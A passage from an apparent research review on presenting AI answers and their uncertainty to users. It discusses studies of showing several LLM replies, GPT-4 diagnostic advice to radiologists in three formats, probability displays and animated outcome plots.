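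Following the majority makes sense if the errors are independent. If each of three passages has a 70% chance of being right and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a language model often makes the same mistake repeatedly. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) give an example in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, where they asked GPT-4 a riddle about three girls. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies began by naming Keira, who can't have one.

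The study had 19 participants, nearly all graduate students. Each considered one question and saw a single reply, a set of ten replies, and a set of ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the model seemed showed no significant difference between these displays. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

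In the interviews, two participants judged the model's reliability by whether its answers agreed. One concluded from the conflicting replies to the riddle that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". The other saw the same main answer ten times to a question about Jupiter and Saturn and thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source. The first judgement was fair, but the second participant would have thought the same if the model had repeated an error ten times.

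Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer if a model is right more than 90% of the time and two if it is less accurate. They base this partly on a simulation that resampled their participants to imitate models of different accuracy. In the simulation, two passages improved comprehension at every level of accuracy, while three generally reduced it. They attribute the reduction to the extra effort of reading three passages and to people simply counting how many passages supported each answer. The advice may not carry over to questions with more than two plausible answers, because two passages would leave some of those answers out.

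### One diagnosis, a list of five or step-by-step reasoning

Doctors often work with a list of possible diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving 101 American radiologists such a list helped them. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images (2,020 assessments in all).

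A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, including any mistakes it made, in one of three forms. One group of 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another 30 saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The remaining 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | AI's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
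|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, the last two columns show how often radiologists gave the first item as their diagnosis. The ranges show how the results varied depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

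Only step-by-step reasoning gave a significant improvement over no AI. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Radiologists often followed a list even when its first item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. Four of the twenty lists did not contain the right diagnosis. One of these was for a woman with an eye melanoma that had spread to other organs, and melanoma was not among the five conditions listed.

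The AI's diagnoses also differed between the formats, so the list format itself may not explain the radiologists' lower accuracy with lists. The first item on the list was right in 13 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 16 for step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists tended to follow the first item, so its accuracy strongly affected theirs. If it had been right in three more cases, and radiologists had got those cases right about 85% of the time instead of about 20%, the group's accuracy would have risen by roughly 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap between the list and step-by-step reasoning.

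Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. First, they looked only at cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, those with step-by-step reasoning 94.0%, those with a single diagnosis 89.6% and those without AI 77.6%. The list did at least as well as the reasoning, but the percentages are consistent with as few as eight cases, and scores this high leave little room for a difference between formats.

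Second, they used all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. But this adjustment can't account for how convincing each wrong diagnosis was. It also depends on the rule for calling a list right. The paper usually counts a list as right if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in it, and in three cases it was listed second.

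In another analysis, which also adjusted for decision time and text length, the list group was 4.8 points below the control group. This is weak evidence against lists, because text length depended mostly on the format. The lists averaged 209 words, the single diagnoses averaged 63, and the control group had no AI text.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for step-by-step reasoning in this setting, but it doesn't show that lists are worse in general. These lists came from an older model and gave no probabilities, so a doctor couldn't tell how much more likely the first item was than the second. Asking for a list can also make the first answer worse, as happened with the model that Puri and colleagues trained to suggest three diagnoses.

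Each case had one correct diagnosis, so these lists are more like a set of possible scans than the two casts of The Jungle Book. Some descriptions may have fitted several diseases, but the study did not separate those cases from ones in which GPT-4 made a mistake.

### Probabilities, ranges and animated samples

A number can show how strongly the evidence favours one answer. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had people predict outcomes, such as whether a student would pass a course, from short descriptions. These questions are underdetermined because two students with the same description can have different results, although each prediction has only one true outcome.

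In the first experiment, 445 people worked without AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and a display of its uncertainty. The prediction alone improved their accuracy considerably. Adding the display brought a small, barely significant further improvement, and people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Few people did better than the AI, 7 of 148 with the display and 2 of 150 with only the prediction.

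These results show the effect of good uncertainty estimates, which deployed systems may not provide. The researchers checked the quality of their estimates against known outcomes before showing them to anyone. They warn that poorly calibrated estimates would probably harm decisions.

In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty either as a single probability or as a distribution, drawn with a needle or with dots. Neither choice made a significant difference. Most people may need only a single probability to decide between two options. Marusich and colleagues also cite studies of weather forecasts, in which people made better decisions with a calibrated chance of rain than with a plain forecast of rain or no rain.

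The format can matter more when the answer is a quantity. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, showed people a likely range for a temperature forecast. Some who saw the range as a picture mistook uncertainty about one value for a definite forecast of how the temperature would vary during the day. A patient who reads that a tumour measures "9 to 14 cubic centimetres" might similarly think it is growing from 9 to 14. "One tumour, probably between 9 and 14 cubic centimetres" is harder to misread.

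Animation avoids this problem by showing one possible outcome at a time. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested this in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*. People who watched a rapid series of random draws were more accurate than those who saw error bars or the shape of the whole distribution when estimating how often one quantity would be larger than another.

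Posterior samples of a scan would suit this kind of display. If a lesion appeared in about three frames out of ten, a doctor could estimate its probability without reading a number, provided the frames were random samples rather than images chosen for variety. But the experiment used simple charts, and a small lesion in a brain scan is much harder to notice in a moving display than a bar that rises and falls.

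### When several answers are right

Of these experiments, the study by Swoopes and colleagues comes closest to true ambiguity. Five of its participants considered who invented the light bulb, a factual question whose answer depends partly on what counts as inventing it. Four others considered the most effective way to keep a healthy work-life balance, a question with many reasonable answers.

Some of these participants welcomed the variety. One who saw ten replies about the light bulb said the extra facts made the model seem knowledgeable, whether or not they were all true. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted the system more when it gave several replies because there was always something to agree with. That isn't a good reason for trust, since a longer list is more likely to contain what the reader already believes. But a third participant thought the advice was inconsistent because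 some replies recommended fixed working hours and others recommended more flexibility.

These comments come from a handful of people, but they show that the same variety of answers can look like knowledge to one reader and confusion to another. In the experiment on Nobel laureates, it was reasonable to think less of an AI that named two countries, because one was wrong. A user who applied the same rule to the film question would think less of a model for giving both casts, even though both are correct.

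Naming the film next to each actor might prevent this mistake, because it explains why there are two names. None of these experiments compared lists that state when each answer applies with lists that don't, or tested whether readers can tell a list of correct answers from a list of guesses at a single answer.
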